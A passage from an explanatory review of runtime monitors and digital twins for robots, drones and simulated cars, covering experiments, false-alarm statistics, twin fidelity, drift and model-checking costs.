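Betzer and colleagues tested only the second property. The robot drove over a yoga mat with objects underneath, at programmed speeds between 0.015 and 0.1 m/s. Without the twin, it got stuck on a bump after about 100 seconds and came free only when its programmed speed returned to 0.1 m/s, at about 250 seconds. Then it got stuck again and stayed there. With the twin, a correction at about 125 seconds got it over the same bump. It also got past two later obstacles with the twin's help.

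The mean squared error, the average of the squared gap between expected and actual speed, fell 41%, from 0.0017 to 0.0010. Its square root, which is easier to interpret, fell 23%, from about 4.1 to 3.2 cm/s. An error of 3.2 cm/s is still large for a robot with a top programmed speed of 10 cm/s, although some of it comes from the short delay before the robot reaches a new speed.

The paper plots only one run with the twin and one without, which is too few to rule out that the robot could have got over the bump without help by meeting it at a slightly different angle. The property also concerns performance rather than safety, since a robot stuck on a yoga mat wastes its battery but isn't about to collide with anything.

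A more serious limitation is that the monitor also changed the robot's behaviour. The experiment used a Python version that added half the gap between commanded and actual speed to the command, with a maximum of 0.22 m/s. If the robot is stuck with a commanded speed of 0.06 m/s, this raises the command to 0.09 m/s, close to the speed at which the robot without the twin freed itself. The experiment therefore measured how much it helps to push harder when stuck, not how many speed gaps the monitor detected or missed, or how often it raised a false alarm. The team tried the TeSSLa version separately on a trace with only five time points.

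The formulas also need more work before anyone relies on them. The text describes the second as a limit on the absolute difference, but the formula catches only a robot that is too slow, not one that slides downhill faster than its wheels turn. The third is meant to catch dust and faulty readings, which differ sharply from the readings on both sides, but it requires every reading to agree with each neighbour. If the tolerance γ is 0.5 metres and a box stands one metre in front of a wall, the wall reading next to the box's edge exceeds its neighbour by a metre, so the monitor would report a fault even though both readings are correct.

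During preparations, the team compared two programs that estimate a robot's position while mapping its surroundings. One relied on the wheel sensors, so it reported movement when the wheels spun and the robot stood still. With that program, the monitor would have checked the wheel sensors against an estimate based on the same sensors, a problem to avoid in any monitor that checks motion. The team chose the other program, which uses only the lidar.

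In *A Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Analysis and Mitigation for Autonomous Robots*, Boudjadar and Frasheri (2025) followed up with the same type of robot and did test the distance to obstacles. They also added a spongy floor and a steep slope. The twin estimates the robot's speed from lidar readings, which works only if the object ahead is stationary. For example, if the distance to a wall ahead falls from 1.50 to 1.48 metres in 0.2 seconds, the robot is moving at 0.1 m/s. When an obstacle was closer than the safety distance for the current speed, the twin sent the robot a command to slow down or stop accelerating.

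The paper reports that the monitors made it possible to mitigate 70% of the "uncertainties" in time, where an uncertainty is a disturbance such as an unexpected floor surface. It doesn't give the total, so the figure could stand for seven out of ten or 70 out of 100. The figure counts successful responses, and a response can fail even when the monitor detects the problem. Some speed corrections came late because of delays between the robot and the twin. The safety-distance rule, as described, also sets the safety distance equal to the braking distance. A robot that breaks this rule may already be too close to stop, so an earlier threshold would be safer.

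### Planted faults in a simulated car

Detection is easier to measure when engineers know where the faults are. Awaad, Elged and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Platforms Using Digital Twin Simulation*, planted faults in Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving software. Apollo drove a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, while a monitor checked events from the simulation. The team calls this setup a digital twin, although no physical car is connected to it.

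The rules build on two international standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a car's electrical and electronic systems malfunction. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a neural network that fails to recognise an object. The team turned the standards' high-level requirements into three properties: keep a safe distance from the car ahead, obey the speed limit, and keep the rate of collisions below a threshold.

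The safe distance needs a formula. Let v be the speed of the following car, u the speed of the car ahead and ρ the following car's response time. The usual form of the formula that the monitor implements is

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

The formula for the required distance assumes that the following car accelerates at its maximum rate until it responds, then brakes gently, while the car ahead brakes as hard as possible. The team set these three rates to 5.4, 2.9 and 9.8 m/s² respectively, with a response time of 0.01 seconds. If both cars travel at 30 km/h, the required distance is about 8.7 metres.

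The published monitor code seems to use B instead of a by mistake in the third term. With such a short response time, this adds only about 13 centimetres to the required distance at 30 km/h. With a response time of half a second, it would add about nine metres, and the monitor would flag many drivers who kept a safe distance.

The monitoring tool, TP-DejaVu, works in two phases. The first does the arithmetic and outputs "true" or "false" for each event. The second checks these outputs against a rule in temporal logic. For the safe distance, the rule requires only that every output be "true". None of the three properties concerns the order of events, so the study tests limit checks and not the transitions of a state machine.

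| Scenario | Planted fault | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Car follows another on a road with a 30 km/h limit | None | None in 135 seconds |
| Car speeds | Apollo doubles the speed limit | 227 of the speed limit in 120 seconds |
| Car follows too closely | Apollo never registers that it is too close and ignores the cost of obstacles | Safe distance only |
| Car follows too closely and the car ahead brakes suddenly | Same as above | Safe distance and collision rate |
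| Car speeds, follows too closely and the car ahead brakes suddenly | Both faults | All three properties |

In every scenario, the monitor reported violations of exactly the properties the team expected. However, the faults were large, and the team had designed them to break particular rules. The monitor also got its distance readings from CARLA's own obstacle detector, which doesn't have the errors of a real camera or radar.

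Each violation in these results is one failed check, so the counts don't measure the number of incidents. In each of the last two scenarios, the car collided once, but the monitor checked the collision rate at every simulation step and recorded violations until the car had driven far enough for the rate to fall. The 227 speed violations could also come from a single episode. In the fault-free run, the monitor checked the speed about 54 times per second. At that rate, 227 failed checks amount to about four seconds of speeding.

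The fault-free run produced no false alarms, which is encouraging, but it lasted only 135 seconds. A monitor that raised false alarms at random every 45 seconds on average, or 80 an hour, would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in that time. Ruling out a false-alarm rate that any driver would find annoying takes many hours of fault-free driving.

The results also leave out how early the monitor warned of the collisions. In the last two scenarios, the car was already following too closely when the car ahead braked, so a safe-distance alarm could have come well before the impact. The time between the alarm and the impact would show whether the warning was useful.

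### Warnings before a drone changes mode

Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center have flown rule monitors on real drones. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) briefly describe these flights in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, a paper about proving that a monitor's code matches its specification. The engineers wrote the rules in Copilot, a language for monitors that read streams of data. Its compiler turns the rules into C code, which calls a function the engineers chose whenever a condition becomes true.

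The monitor ran as an application in NASA's Core Flight System and read status information from the drone's other components. It warned of potentially dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal.

In a finite-state machine, the transition from Manual to Autopilot would have the guard "GPS signal present". An observer that compares reported states can detect a violation only after the drone has changed mode. A monitor that can read the GPS status can evaluate the guard and warn the pilot while the drone is still in manual mode.

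Of the tests in this section, these flights come closest to checking a drone twin's guards on a real aircraft. They show that engineers could put such a monitor on a drone and get warnings from it. But Scott and colleagues don't report the number of flights, warnings or false alarms, or whether the monitor missed any dangerous changes, so the detection rate is unknown.

The paper also contains a separation rule that could replace the fixed 40 metres of the drone twin. Aircraft are "well clear" of each other if they are far enough apart and aren't about to come too close. Let s be the horizontal position of one aircraft relative to the other, and v its relative velocity. If both keep their course and speed, the time until they are closest is

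t = −(s · v)/|v|²

and the distance between them at that moment is |s + tv|. The horizontal part of the rule fails if the aircraft are already too close, or if this predicted distance is too small and t is below a set limit. A similar condition covers height, and the monitor reports a violation when both parts fail.

Suppose the minimum distance is 40 metres and the time limit is 10 seconds. Two drones at the same height are 120 metres apart and fly straight towards each other with a closing speed of 15 m/s. They would meet in eight seconds, so the monitor raises an alarm immediately. A fixed 40-metre rule would raise the alarm more than five seconds later. If the drones were on parallel tracks 60 metres apart, the monitor would raise no alarm. Scott and colleagues used this monitor to try out their proof tool and report no flight results for the monitor.

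### Monitors as a service

Engineers who want to repeat such tests need a way to connect a monitor to a twin. Kristensen, Bonizzi and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Verification of Autonomous Systems utilizing Digital Twins as a Service*, demonstrate five ways on a shared platform where users build and run twins. Their example is an incubator, a heated box that should stay near a set temperature. Its twin predicts the temperature and compares the prediction with the sensors. If the two differ in a way that suggests an open lid, another part of the twin lowers the target temperature to save energy. The monitor checks that this happens in time:

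□(anomaly → ◇[0, 3] energy saving)

A drone's braking deadline has the same form.

The first version tests the parts of the twin in simulation before deployment, with an artificial anomaly after 60 seconds. The second uses the same monitor on live messages while the twin is running. The third runs the monitor on a separate server, so engineers can stop or restart it independently. The fourth raises an alarm if energy saving doesn't begin in time, and the fifth itself switches on energy saving.

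The meaning of the deadline changes between versions. The text gives it as three seconds, but the monitor in the first three versions counts three steps. In the second and third versions, the monitor advances one step with each new message from the twin, so the deadline's actual length depends on how often messages arrive.

As in the TurtleBot experiment, the fifth version can't detect that its own command has failed. It switches on energy saving itself, so it no longer reads whether energy saving is active. A vehicle that relies on a monitor to intervene would need a second check that the intervention worked.

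All five versions also inherit the twin's mistakes, so if the twin fails to detect an open lid, the monitor reports no violation. Kristensen and colleagues wrote a tutorial, so they show that the connections can be made but don't measure detection rates.

A twin can also be too slow for the vehicle. *Verification of Digital Twins using Classical & Statistical Model Checking* (2025) found that the twin of a self-driving truck worked correctly and did not deadlock, but did not meet its timing requirements. A runtime check that uses such a twin may compare what the truck is doing now with what it should have been doing a moment ago.

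### What the tests measured

Recent work on drone swarms has moved towards statistical detection. *TRIBES* (2026) simulated drones facing false signals, radio jamming and attackers who posed as several drones at once. It reports that digital twins detected compromised drones with high accuracy and few false alarms. These twins look for anomalies, so a drone can trigger an alarm even if it makes only declared transitions. As with *Trial by Twin*, the result supports using twins to judge other drones but doesn't test the comparison with a finite-state machine.

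The most informative figures for state machines come from Chambers and colleagues, whose checker found eight real faults and raised three false alarms in 11,160 simulated flights. More than a quarter of the reported cases were wrong, even though the checker had full access to both state machines. Nobody knows how many faults it missed, because the team was looking for unknown faults in existing software. A better test would combine their state machines and large number of flights with the planted faults of the Apollo study.

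| Vehicle | Real or simulated | Property checked | Violations | False alarms | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23-state drone twin (Iqbal and colleagues) | Neither | Declared behaviour | No test | No test | Everything |
| TurtleBot3 (Betzer and colleagues) | Real | Expected speed close to actual speed | No count of detections | Not reported | Detection, collision avoidance |
| TurtleBot3 (Boudjadar and Frasheri) | Real | Safe distance to obstacles, speed | 70% of disturbances mitigated in time | Not reported | Missed violations |
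| Apollo car (Awaad and colleagues) | Simulated | Safe distance, speed limit, collision rate | All expected types detected | None in 135 seconds | Warning time, effect of sensor errors |
| NASA drones (Scott and colleagues) | Real | Safe mode changes | Warnings given, number not reported | Not reported | Detection rate |
| Search-and-rescue drone (Chambers and colleagues) | Simulated | Transitions between mission states and flight modes | 8 real faults | 3 | Missed faults |
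| Drone swarm (*TRIBES*) | Simulated | Anomalous behaviour | "High accuracy" | "Few" | Departures from a state machine |

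## How faithful must the twin be, and who checks the twin?

The twin only has to reproduce the behaviour that the check compares. If it allows too wide a range of behaviour, the check misses violations. For example, a twin whose Cruising state covers every speed up to 25 m/s can't reveal a drone that declares 15 m/s and then flies at 20 m/s. If the range is too narrow, gusts and sensor errors cause false alarms.

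### What noise does to a strict check

Suppose the twin predicts how far along its route a drone should be, and the drone follows the prediction perfectly. Its position sensor has a random error with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 metres. The monitor takes 10 readings a second and raises an alarm when one differs from the prediction by more than 3σ, or 1.5 metres. If the errors are independent and follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, a reading crosses that limit with a probability of 0.0027. An hour has 36,000 readings, so the monitor will raise about

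36,000 × 0.0027 ≈ 97

false alarms an hour against a drone that has done nothing wrong.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by widening the limit. At 4σ (2 metres) the monitor raises about 2.3 false alarms an hour, and at 5σ (2.5 metres) about one in 48 hours of flying. But at 5σ, a drone that is really two metres off its declared path will usually pass the check.

They can also keep the limit at 3σ and require three readings in a row to cross it. The probability of a false alarm then falls to 0.0027³, or about one in 50 million, which means one false alarm in roughly 1,400 hours. The verdict comes at least 0.2 seconds after the first bad reading, and often much later, because a single reading inside the limit restarts the count. The table shows the average number of readings before the monitor raises an alarm.

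| True deviation from the twin | Alarm on one reading | Alarm on three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m (2σ) | 6.3 | 296 |
| 1.5 m (3σ) | 2 | 14 |
| 2 m (4σ) | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| 2.5 m (5σ) | 1.0 | 3.1 |

The rule adds a delay of a few tenths of a second when the deviation is large, and a drone at 15 m/s covers several metres in that time. When the deviation is one metre, the rule lengthens the wait from less than a second to half a minute.

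The 1,400-hour figure depends on the errors being independent, which is as doubtful here as it was for the declared success rates. A satellite receiver's error can drift slowly over minutes, so three bad readings in a row may be nearly as common as one. Engineers would have to measure how long errors last on their own hardware before relying on such a rule.

Noise causes errors in a finite-state machine when sensor readings are converted into events. If "obstacle near" means closer than 40 metres, a drone hovering 40.2 metres from a mast will report the event on about a third of its readings, and the machine will switch back and forth between Cruising and Avoiding. A common remedy is to use two thresholds, for example "obstacle near" below 40 metres and "path clear" only above 45. This stops the switching, but a drone that should have resumed cruising at 42 metres stays in Avoiding.

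### Measuring fidelity by aligning traces

In *Measuring the Fidelity of a Physical and a Digital Twin*, Muñoz, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) measure fidelity by comparing recorded traces of a machine and its twin. They argue that fidelity can only be judged for a specific purpose and scenario. For example, a twin used to check whether a crane's arm will hit something needs the right sequence of positions but may not need the right timing.

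Their method first decides whether two snapshots, one from each trace, are similar enough. Each quantity has a tolerance, usually two to three times the accuracy of the sensor. If the difference is within the tolerance, the similarity is

1 − difference/tolerance

and otherwise it is zero. For an elevator whose accelerometer is accurate to 0.05 m/s², they chose a tolerance of 0.15 m/s². Accelerations of 0.70 and 0.76 m/s² therefore have a similarity of 0.6. When a snapshot contains several quantities, one outside its tolerance is enough to make the whole snapshot fail. Named states and true-or-false values have to be identical, so the current state of a finite-state machine either matches or doesn't.

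The Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to align DNA sequences, then aligns the two traces. It keeps the snapshots in order, pairs each with at most one snapshot from the other trace, and leaves a gap where there is no good match. It picks the alignment with the highest total similarity after subtracting penalties for gaps. The penalty for opening a gap is ten times the penalty for extending one, so a delay appears as one long gap instead of dozens of short ones.

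In the first attempt, the algorithm left two of the elevator's four acceleration peaks unaligned. The elevator changed speed only 10% of the time, and snapshots taken at constant speed match almost perfectly, so the algorithm aligned those instead. Muñoz and colleagues fixed this by giving the constant-speed snapshots a very low weight. The same problem would affect drones. A delivery drone cruises steadily for most of its flight, so its twin could get a good score for matching the cruising, which matters least.

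The result is three numbers: the percentage of snapshots that match, and the largest and average distances between matched snapshots. As a rule of thumb, the researchers reject a twin if fewer than 90% of snapshots match and accept the alignment if more than 95% do. Between those thresholds, they look at the distances.

| System | Scenario | Snapshots matched |
|---|---|---|
| Elevator, commercial simulator | Down four floors and up again | 94% |
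| Elevator, simpler model | Same | 83% |
| Incubator, detailed model | Heater on for 3 s, off for 2 s | 89–92% |
| Incubator, detailed model | Heater on for 30 s, off for 20 s | 97–98% |
| Incubator, simple model | Heater on for 30 s, off for 20 s | 72–77% |
| Robotic arm | Slow movements | 91–92% |
| Robotic arm | Picking up and moving an object | 78–79% |
| Lego car | Driving and turning | 70% |

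The same detailed incubator model passes with slow heating cycles but is doubtful with fast ones. Similarly, a drone's twin may match the drone in straight flight but not in quick turns, so a single fidelity score for the twin would be misleading. A mismatch also does not always mean the model is wrong. The robotic arm's model described the movements the user wanted, but the arm was too slow to make them.

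The tolerance has a large effect on the score. Widening it from 0.2 to 2 °C raised the simple incubator model's match from 54% to 84%, though the model was no better. In the Lego car's trace, the tolerance hid a deliberate increase in speed. It did not hide two collisions that the twin had failed to predict, because "collision" is either true or false.

A high match percentage is also weak evidence of safety. If a drone spends six seconds of a ten-minute flight too close to another aircraft, 99% of its snapshots can still match. The distances may not reveal the problem either, since they cover only matched snapshots. When the researchers planted false accelerations in the elevator's trace, the match fell from 94% to 75%, but the distances stayed the same.

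Alignment also matches behaviour that happens late. A drone that starts braking two seconds late goes through the same states as its twin, so the algorithm pairs them and records a gap. This is useful when the two clocks are out of sync, but if the drone has a deadline for braking, the delay is itself the violation. The method also allows a tolerance on the timestamp, but the researchers left it out of their examples so that they could find similar behaviour despite delays.

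All of these checks happen after the run. In *Towards Measuring Digital Twins Fidelity at Runtime*, Muñoz, Troya and Vallecillo (2024) tried a live version by replaying the elevator's data. The algorithm compares every snapshot with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the trace's length. To limit it, they aligned only the most recent snapshots. With a two-second window and a two-second delay between elevator and twin, the match dropped sharply at every change of speed. With a ten-second window, it never fell below 77%, and the delay produced a steady 20% of gaps. But the longer window hides brief faults, since three bad snapshots make up 15% of a window of 20 and only 3% of a window of 100. They have yet to work out when to raise an alarm, how long an anomaly should last before they raise one, and whether the method is fast enough.

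### Testing a model of continuous motion

If the twin is a physics model that receives the vehicle's commands as they happen, engineers can compare the twin with the vehicle at each instant without aligning anything. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (Mertens and Denil, 2025) applies measures during operation that engineers normally use while designing a model. Its case study is a gantry crane of the kind found in ports.

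The most familiar measure is the root mean square error,

√(Σ(Pᵢ − Dᵢ)²/N)

where Pᵢ is the twin's prediction, Dᵢ the measurement and N the number of readings. It has the same unit as the measurement but hides short deviations. If a drone is 10 centimetres from its predicted position for ten minutes, except for one second when it is three metres away, the error is only 16 centimetres.

The normalised distance, |Pᵢ − Dᵢ|/σᵢ, works like the 3σ limit above, except that σᵢ is now the spread of the twin's own predictions. Engineers estimate this spread by running the simulation many times, slightly varying whatever they don't know exactly, such as the starting position. The measure becomes unreliable when the spread is close to zero. Relative error, which divides by the prediction, is similarly unreliable when the prediction is close to zero, as it is for the speed of a hovering drone. If the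 predicted speed is 0.02 m/s and the measured speed is 0.10 m/s, the relative error is 400%, though nothing is wrong. Mertens and Denil leave such points out.

For safety, the maximum error matters more than the average error, and engineers often check whether every measurement falls inside the range the model allows. This is called reachset conformance, because the model computes the set of all states the vehicle could reach. Suppose a drone is modelled as braking at between 3.5 and 4.5 m/s². Starting at 10 m/s, it should have covered between 7.75 and 8.25 metres after one second, and between 11 and 13 metres after two. If a worn drone brakes at only 3 m/s², it will have covered 8.5 metres after one second. That is 25 centimetres outside the range, too little for a sensor with an error of half a metre to detect reliably. After two seconds it will have covered 14 metres, which is one metre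 outside the range.

If the drone passes, any safety property that holds across the model's whole range also holds for the measured behaviour. Engineers can always make a drone pass by widening the range, for instance to 2–6 m/s². But the model may then be too loose to prove anything useful, and a monitor based on it would accept the worn drone.

A twin can also be right on average but wrong in every case. Suppose a drone can fly for 24 minutes in calm air and 16 in wind, and its twin always predicts 20. If half the days are windy, the prediction is correct on average, but a drone relying on it will start trips it can't finish. *Subtrace-Conditional Validation of Simulation Models and Digital Twins* (2026) addresses this kind of error with statistical tests that run the simulation on recorded real inputs. Comparing the twin and the machine under the same inputs is a stronger test than comparing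 their overall results.

Who sets the tolerance, and when, also matters. *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) gives a procedure for twins of computer networks that would also suit vehicles. Engineers choose the quantities that matter and a tolerance for each, then run the same test on the real system and the twin at the same time. Before collecting data, they also write down which runs will count as failed. Otherwise, they might be tempted to blame the wind whenever a flight doesn't match the twin.

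For twins that assign probabilities to the next state, Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, score each prediction once the next state is known. One of their scores is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened. Say a twin predicts that a cruising drone will be in Cruising a second later with a probability of 90%, in Avoiding with 8% and in Landing with 2%. If the drone is still cruising, the score is

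(0.90 − 1)² + 0.08² + 0.02² ≈ 0.02

If it is landing, the score is about 1.78, close to the worst possible value of 2. One landing doesn't prove the twin wrong, because the twin includes landing as a possible outcome. The monitor therefore keeps a running average with a margin of error designed to hold at every moment of the run. A variant gives more weight to transitions that matter for safety. Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitors on standard probabilistic models, not on vehicles, and assumed that the monitor can observe the system's state, which an outside observer of a drone often can't.

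### Why a good twin goes bad

A twin that passed all these tests may fail them a few months later because the physical system has changed. Mertens and Denil point out that wear, maintenance and user error change physical systems after deployment, whereas software stays the same until someone changes it.

**Payload** can change a drone's behaviour within one trip. A multirotor drone brakes by tilting, so it has to split its thrust between slowing down and staying up. If its maximum thrust is 1.5 times its weight, it can brake at up to

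g√(1.5² − 1) ≈ 11 m/s²

without losing height, ignoring air resistance. Add a parcel that weighs a quarter as much as the drone, and the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.2. The maximum braking falls to about 6.5 m/s², a loss of 41%. Real autopilots limit the tilt and brake more gently, but a parcel drone may still need one set of guards for the way out and another for the way back.

Wind changes from minute to minute. A drone that flies at 10 m/s through the air has a ground speed of 5 m/s against a 5 m/s headwind, so a twin that predicts ground speed needs a wind estimate or a wide tolerance. Wear, such as a chipped rotor or an old battery, changes the drone's behaviour more slowly, a little on every flight.

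A software update can make a twin outdated. A new autopilot version may add a flight mode or change the conditions for leaving one, and a twin that describes the old version will then raise false alarms or have no state for what the drone is doing. The operator knows when the software is updated, so it makes sense to tie each twin to a software version and test it again after an update.

### Teaching the twin the fault

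Engineers can correct drift by updating the twin from the vehicle's own data. Mertens and Denil do this by re-estimating the parameters from the system's history when their measures show that the model no longer fits. This is useful for a twin that predicts maintenance but dangerous for one that judges the vehicle, because the new parameters will fit a faulty vehicle as readily as a healthy one.

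If a drone that should brake at 4 m/s² now manages only 3, a check against the old twin raises an alarm. Updating the twin to predict 3 m/s² stops the alarm, because the prediction matches the drone again. But from 16 m/s the drone now needs almost 43 metres to stop instead of 32. Unless someone also recalculates the guards that depend on braking, the check will pass a drone that can no longer keep its distance.

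Slow faults can go undetected even when each update to the twin is small. Suppose a motor loses 0.2% of its remaining thrust on every flight, engineers update the twin after each one, and the check tolerates a difference of 5% from the latest twin. The check will never raise an alarm, even though the motor has lost 18% of its thrust after 100 flights. A check against the original twin would have raised an alarm on the 26th flight.

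Muzy (2026), in *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems*, builds this distinction into a general method. It checks the limits on each segment of a run and on all the segments joined together, and treats digital twins as the case where operation is open-ended and drift accumulates. The method is theoretical, and its examples have no measured results.

Never updating the twin is also a poor solution, because a healthy drone's battery ages, and a twin that ignores this will eventually raise an alarm on every flight. A reasonable compromise would be to let data update physical quantities such as mass or battery capacity, but only within limits set for the original machine, and never to let it update safety rules such as the 40-metre separation. Whenever braking or thrust changes, the guards that depend on it must change too.

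Engineers could also keep the original twin running beside the updated one. Henzinger and colleagues' monitor compares a model's predictions with those of a trusted reference model, and can often identify the better one after a few hundred observations. If the updated twin becomes much better than the original at predicting the drone's behavior, the drone has changed, and a mechanic should find out why before anyone accepts the new twin.

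### Verifying a twin before flight

Comparing traces won't reveal that a twin mishandles two messages in an unusual order if no recording contains that order. To find such errors, Huang and colleagues use a model checker on the twin of a small fixed-wing drone. The drone is real, but they did the verification entirely in a model.

*Formal Verification of Digital Twins with TLA and Information Leakage Control* (Huang, Varshney and Willcox, 2024), an earlier version of the work, describes how this twin manages the drone's structural health. Sensors on the wings measure strain and temperature and send the readings by Bluetooth. The twin estimates how much structural health remains and commands either a gentle 2g turn or an aggressive 3g turn, which is more likely to cause damage.

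The finite-state machine has separate variables for the drone's true health s, the readings the sensors send, the readings the twin receives, the twin's estimate d, the command the twin sends and the command the drone receives. Messages wait in queues between being sent and being received.

The main requirement is that the twin and the drone synchronise:

◇(dist(d, s) ≤ ε)

The estimate must at some point come within ε of the true health. Huang and colleagues can't check this directly, partly because no sensor measures the true health, so they split the requirement into two parts. The estimate has to track the drone, and the drone has to respond correctly to commands. They then split each part further, until every transition in the machine has its own small conditions. The model checker can verify some of these, and the engineers have to assume the others.

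| Transition | Obligations in the model | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor sends a reading | The reading goes into the queue as soon as it exists | The sensor works |
| The twin receives a reading | An old reading never replaces a newer one | The Bluetooth receiver works |
| The twin updates its estimate | The inputs come from about the same time, and the estimate changes within set limits | The predictive model is right |
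| The twin sends a command | A low estimate permits only the gentle turn | The control logic is right |
| The drone receives a command | Only a newer command replaces the last one | The Bluetooth receiver works |
| The drone's health changes | Health never increases | The physics model matches reality |

The synchronisation property is weak because "eventually" requires the estimate to be right only once, and it may be wrong for the rest of the flight. In the model, the initial estimate is never more than one point from the true health, so with ε = 1 the property would hold before take-off. A runtime check needs the estimate to stay close, which would be written □(dist(d, s) ≤ ε). The proof also assumes fairness, meaning that a message that keeps getting the chance to arrive will eventually do so, and therefore doesn't cover a drone whose radio has failed permanently.

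### The stale command

The most useful result was the stale command mentioned earlier, which broke the rule that each command the drone executes must have a later timestamp than the last. The 2024 version gives the clearest account of how it happened:

1. No command has arrived yet, so the drone executes a backup command with timestamp 1.
2. The twin computes a command, also with timestamp 1, and sends it.
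3. The drone receives the command.
4. The drone executes it, although its timestamp is no later than that of the backup.

This sequence takes only one backup and one command, and each component works correctly. Huang and colleagues remark that a missing timestamp check is obvious in hindsight but easy to overlook while writing the specification.

It is still unclear how to handle commands with equal timestamps. The corrected transition rejects a command with the same timestamp as the last, but the obligations listed in the paper's appendix cover only older and newer commands. It is also unclear whether the drone should prefer a backup command to one the twin has just computed from real data, merely because both have the same timestamp. A model checker can't answer that question, only force someone to decide.

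### How far the search can reach

The amount of computation needed for model checking depends on how many states the twin and drone can reach together. The baseline model has two sensors, sensor noise of at most one point, a message-delay limit of two and an initial health of two. The team then changed one setting at a time and ran the checks on a machine with 64 processor cores.

| Model | Distinct states | Time |
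|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.6 million | 15 hours |
| Initial health of 3 | 24.7 million | 45 hours |
| Third sensor | 13.5 million | 48 hours |
| Message-delay limit of 3 | 15.3 million | 39 hours |
| Sensor noise of up to two points | 15.8 million | 17 hours |
| One step split in two | 1.2 million | 2 hours |

One extra point of health nearly doubles the number of states. A third sensor adds only 8% more states but more than triples the running time. The table in the 2024 version shows that the three-sensor model has 13.5 million distinct states, or 42 million counting repeat visits. The text misleadingly gives 13.5 million as the number of states for two sensors and 42 million as the number for three. That version also reports about 15 hours for the baseline on only 10 cores, so the times are at best a rough guide.

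In the baseline, the drone executes a turn and suffers the damage in a single step. The last row is the strangest because splitting this into two steps should add states in between, but the number of states fell by 90%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model checker can simplify more when the steps are smaller. Another possibility is that the two-step model covers less behaviour. Each run has a maximum length, and if the extra step uses up some of it, runs may end sooner and reach fewer states.

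### What the proof leaves out

In the baseline model, the drone's health can only be 0, 1 or 2. The real estimate runs up to 100, and one of the paper's example guards depends on whether health is above 50, which can never be true in the baseline model. Engineers would have to lower the threshold to match the smaller scale and argue that the small model still behaves like the large one.

Huang and colleagues reply that many design errors appear in small, bounded models, an idea known as the small-scope hypothesis. A larger range helps only if it adds a new kind of behaviour, so three battery values can be enough. The stale command supports their case, since a model with a single command would have exposed it. But the argument is only about what usually happens, and an error that needs four delayed messages won't appear in a model that allows three.

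The proof assumes that the physics model is accurate, as the table of obligations shows. If real 3g turns do twice the damage the model allows, the drone may break even though the proof is valid. A model checker can't find a wrong damage rate, so flight data also need to be compared with the model's predictions. That comparison can't replace the model checker, because it can't rule out a rare ordering of messages.

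The program that runs on the drone may also differ from the specification. The model checker does not check the real twin's Python code, and a programmer who forgets the timestamp check will bring back the stale command. Huang and colleagues treat matching the code to the specification as a separate task. The specification also needs careful reading, because its rule for turns differs between the appendix and the main text. The appendix allows only the gentle turn when the estimate is low, while an illustrative rule in the main text requires the aggressive turn when the estimate is high and allows either when it is low. A model checker will catch this discrepancy only if someone has also specified which rule is correct.

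Finally, a proof finished before take-off rests on assumptions that must still hold in flight. Muzy argues that a property proved on a model carries over to the real system only as long as the proof's assumptions hold, and some of those assumptions are easy to monitor. If the proof allows for at most three waiting messages, the drone can count the messages in its queue. The proof stops covering the flight when a fourth arrives, although nothing has necessarily gone wrong.

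## What do the checks cost in computing and delay?

Checking a vehicle against a state machine requires running the monitor, producing the events it reads, sending data to it if it runs elsewhere, and waiting for its verdict. Running the monitor usually takes microseconds. The other steps can together take tenths of a second, in which a fast drone covers several metres. All these steps recur throughout every flight, unlike model checking, which took Huang and colleagues hours but happens before take-off.

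### One step of the machine

When an event arrives, the monitor of a deterministic machine looks up the current state, evaluates the guards of the transitions that the event could trigger, and stores the new state. The current state holds everything about earlier events that affects the check, so the monitor doesn't revisit them, and a step takes no longer after 40 minutes of flight than after one minute. Memory use doesn't grow either. Five bits can record which of 23 states a drone is in, and each clock or counter in the guards adds a few bytes.

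Platum, the checker for flight-plan uploads, works this way. Amorim and colleagues ran it on an Apple M4 desktop computer with a simulated ArduPilot drone. A step took 0.12 microseconds while the monitor was idle and 3.88 microseconds during an upload, and the monitor's own data took up a few hundred bytes. The small processor in a flight controller is much slower than an M4, but even if it were a hundred times slower, a step would take less than 0.4 milliseconds.

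Predictable timing matters as much as speed. Platum's predecessor, DATUM, ran on OCaml, a language whose programs pause at irregular moments to free unused memory. Amorim and colleagues point out that a pause of a few milliseconds can make a real-time system miss a deadline. Platum reserves all its memory in advance, so it has no such pauses.

### Where the cost grows

Some rules need much larger machines. Suppose the drone has to brake exactly ten steps after every "obstacle near" event. The monitor must record which of the last ten steps contained that event, so a deterministic machine needs a state for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories. A 20-step delay requires more than a million states. In the worst case, the number of states in a machine generated from an LTL formula grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length. But an engineer can avoid a million-row table by storing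 the 20-step history as 20 bits and shifting them by one at each step.

When a monitor can't observe which of 23 states a drone is in, it can track the set of states the drone might be in. There are 2²³ such sets, or about 8.4 million, but the monitor only has to store the current one, which takes 23 bits. When a reading arrives, it works out the next set with at most 23 lookups instead of one.

Tracking uncertain numbers takes more computation than tracking uncertain states. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (2026) extends RTLola, a language for monitors that read streams of sensor data, so that a value can be an interval or an "affine form", a central value plus a list of error terms. With these lists, the monitor can account for errors that two values share. For example, if a satellite receiver places a drone too far east by the same unknown amount all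 day, between 0 and 2 metres, the distance between two of its positions is exact because the errors cancel. Plain intervals would give that distance an uncertainty of two metres either way. New readings add error terms, so the monitor has to prune the lists regularly, which means processing all of them together as a matrix.

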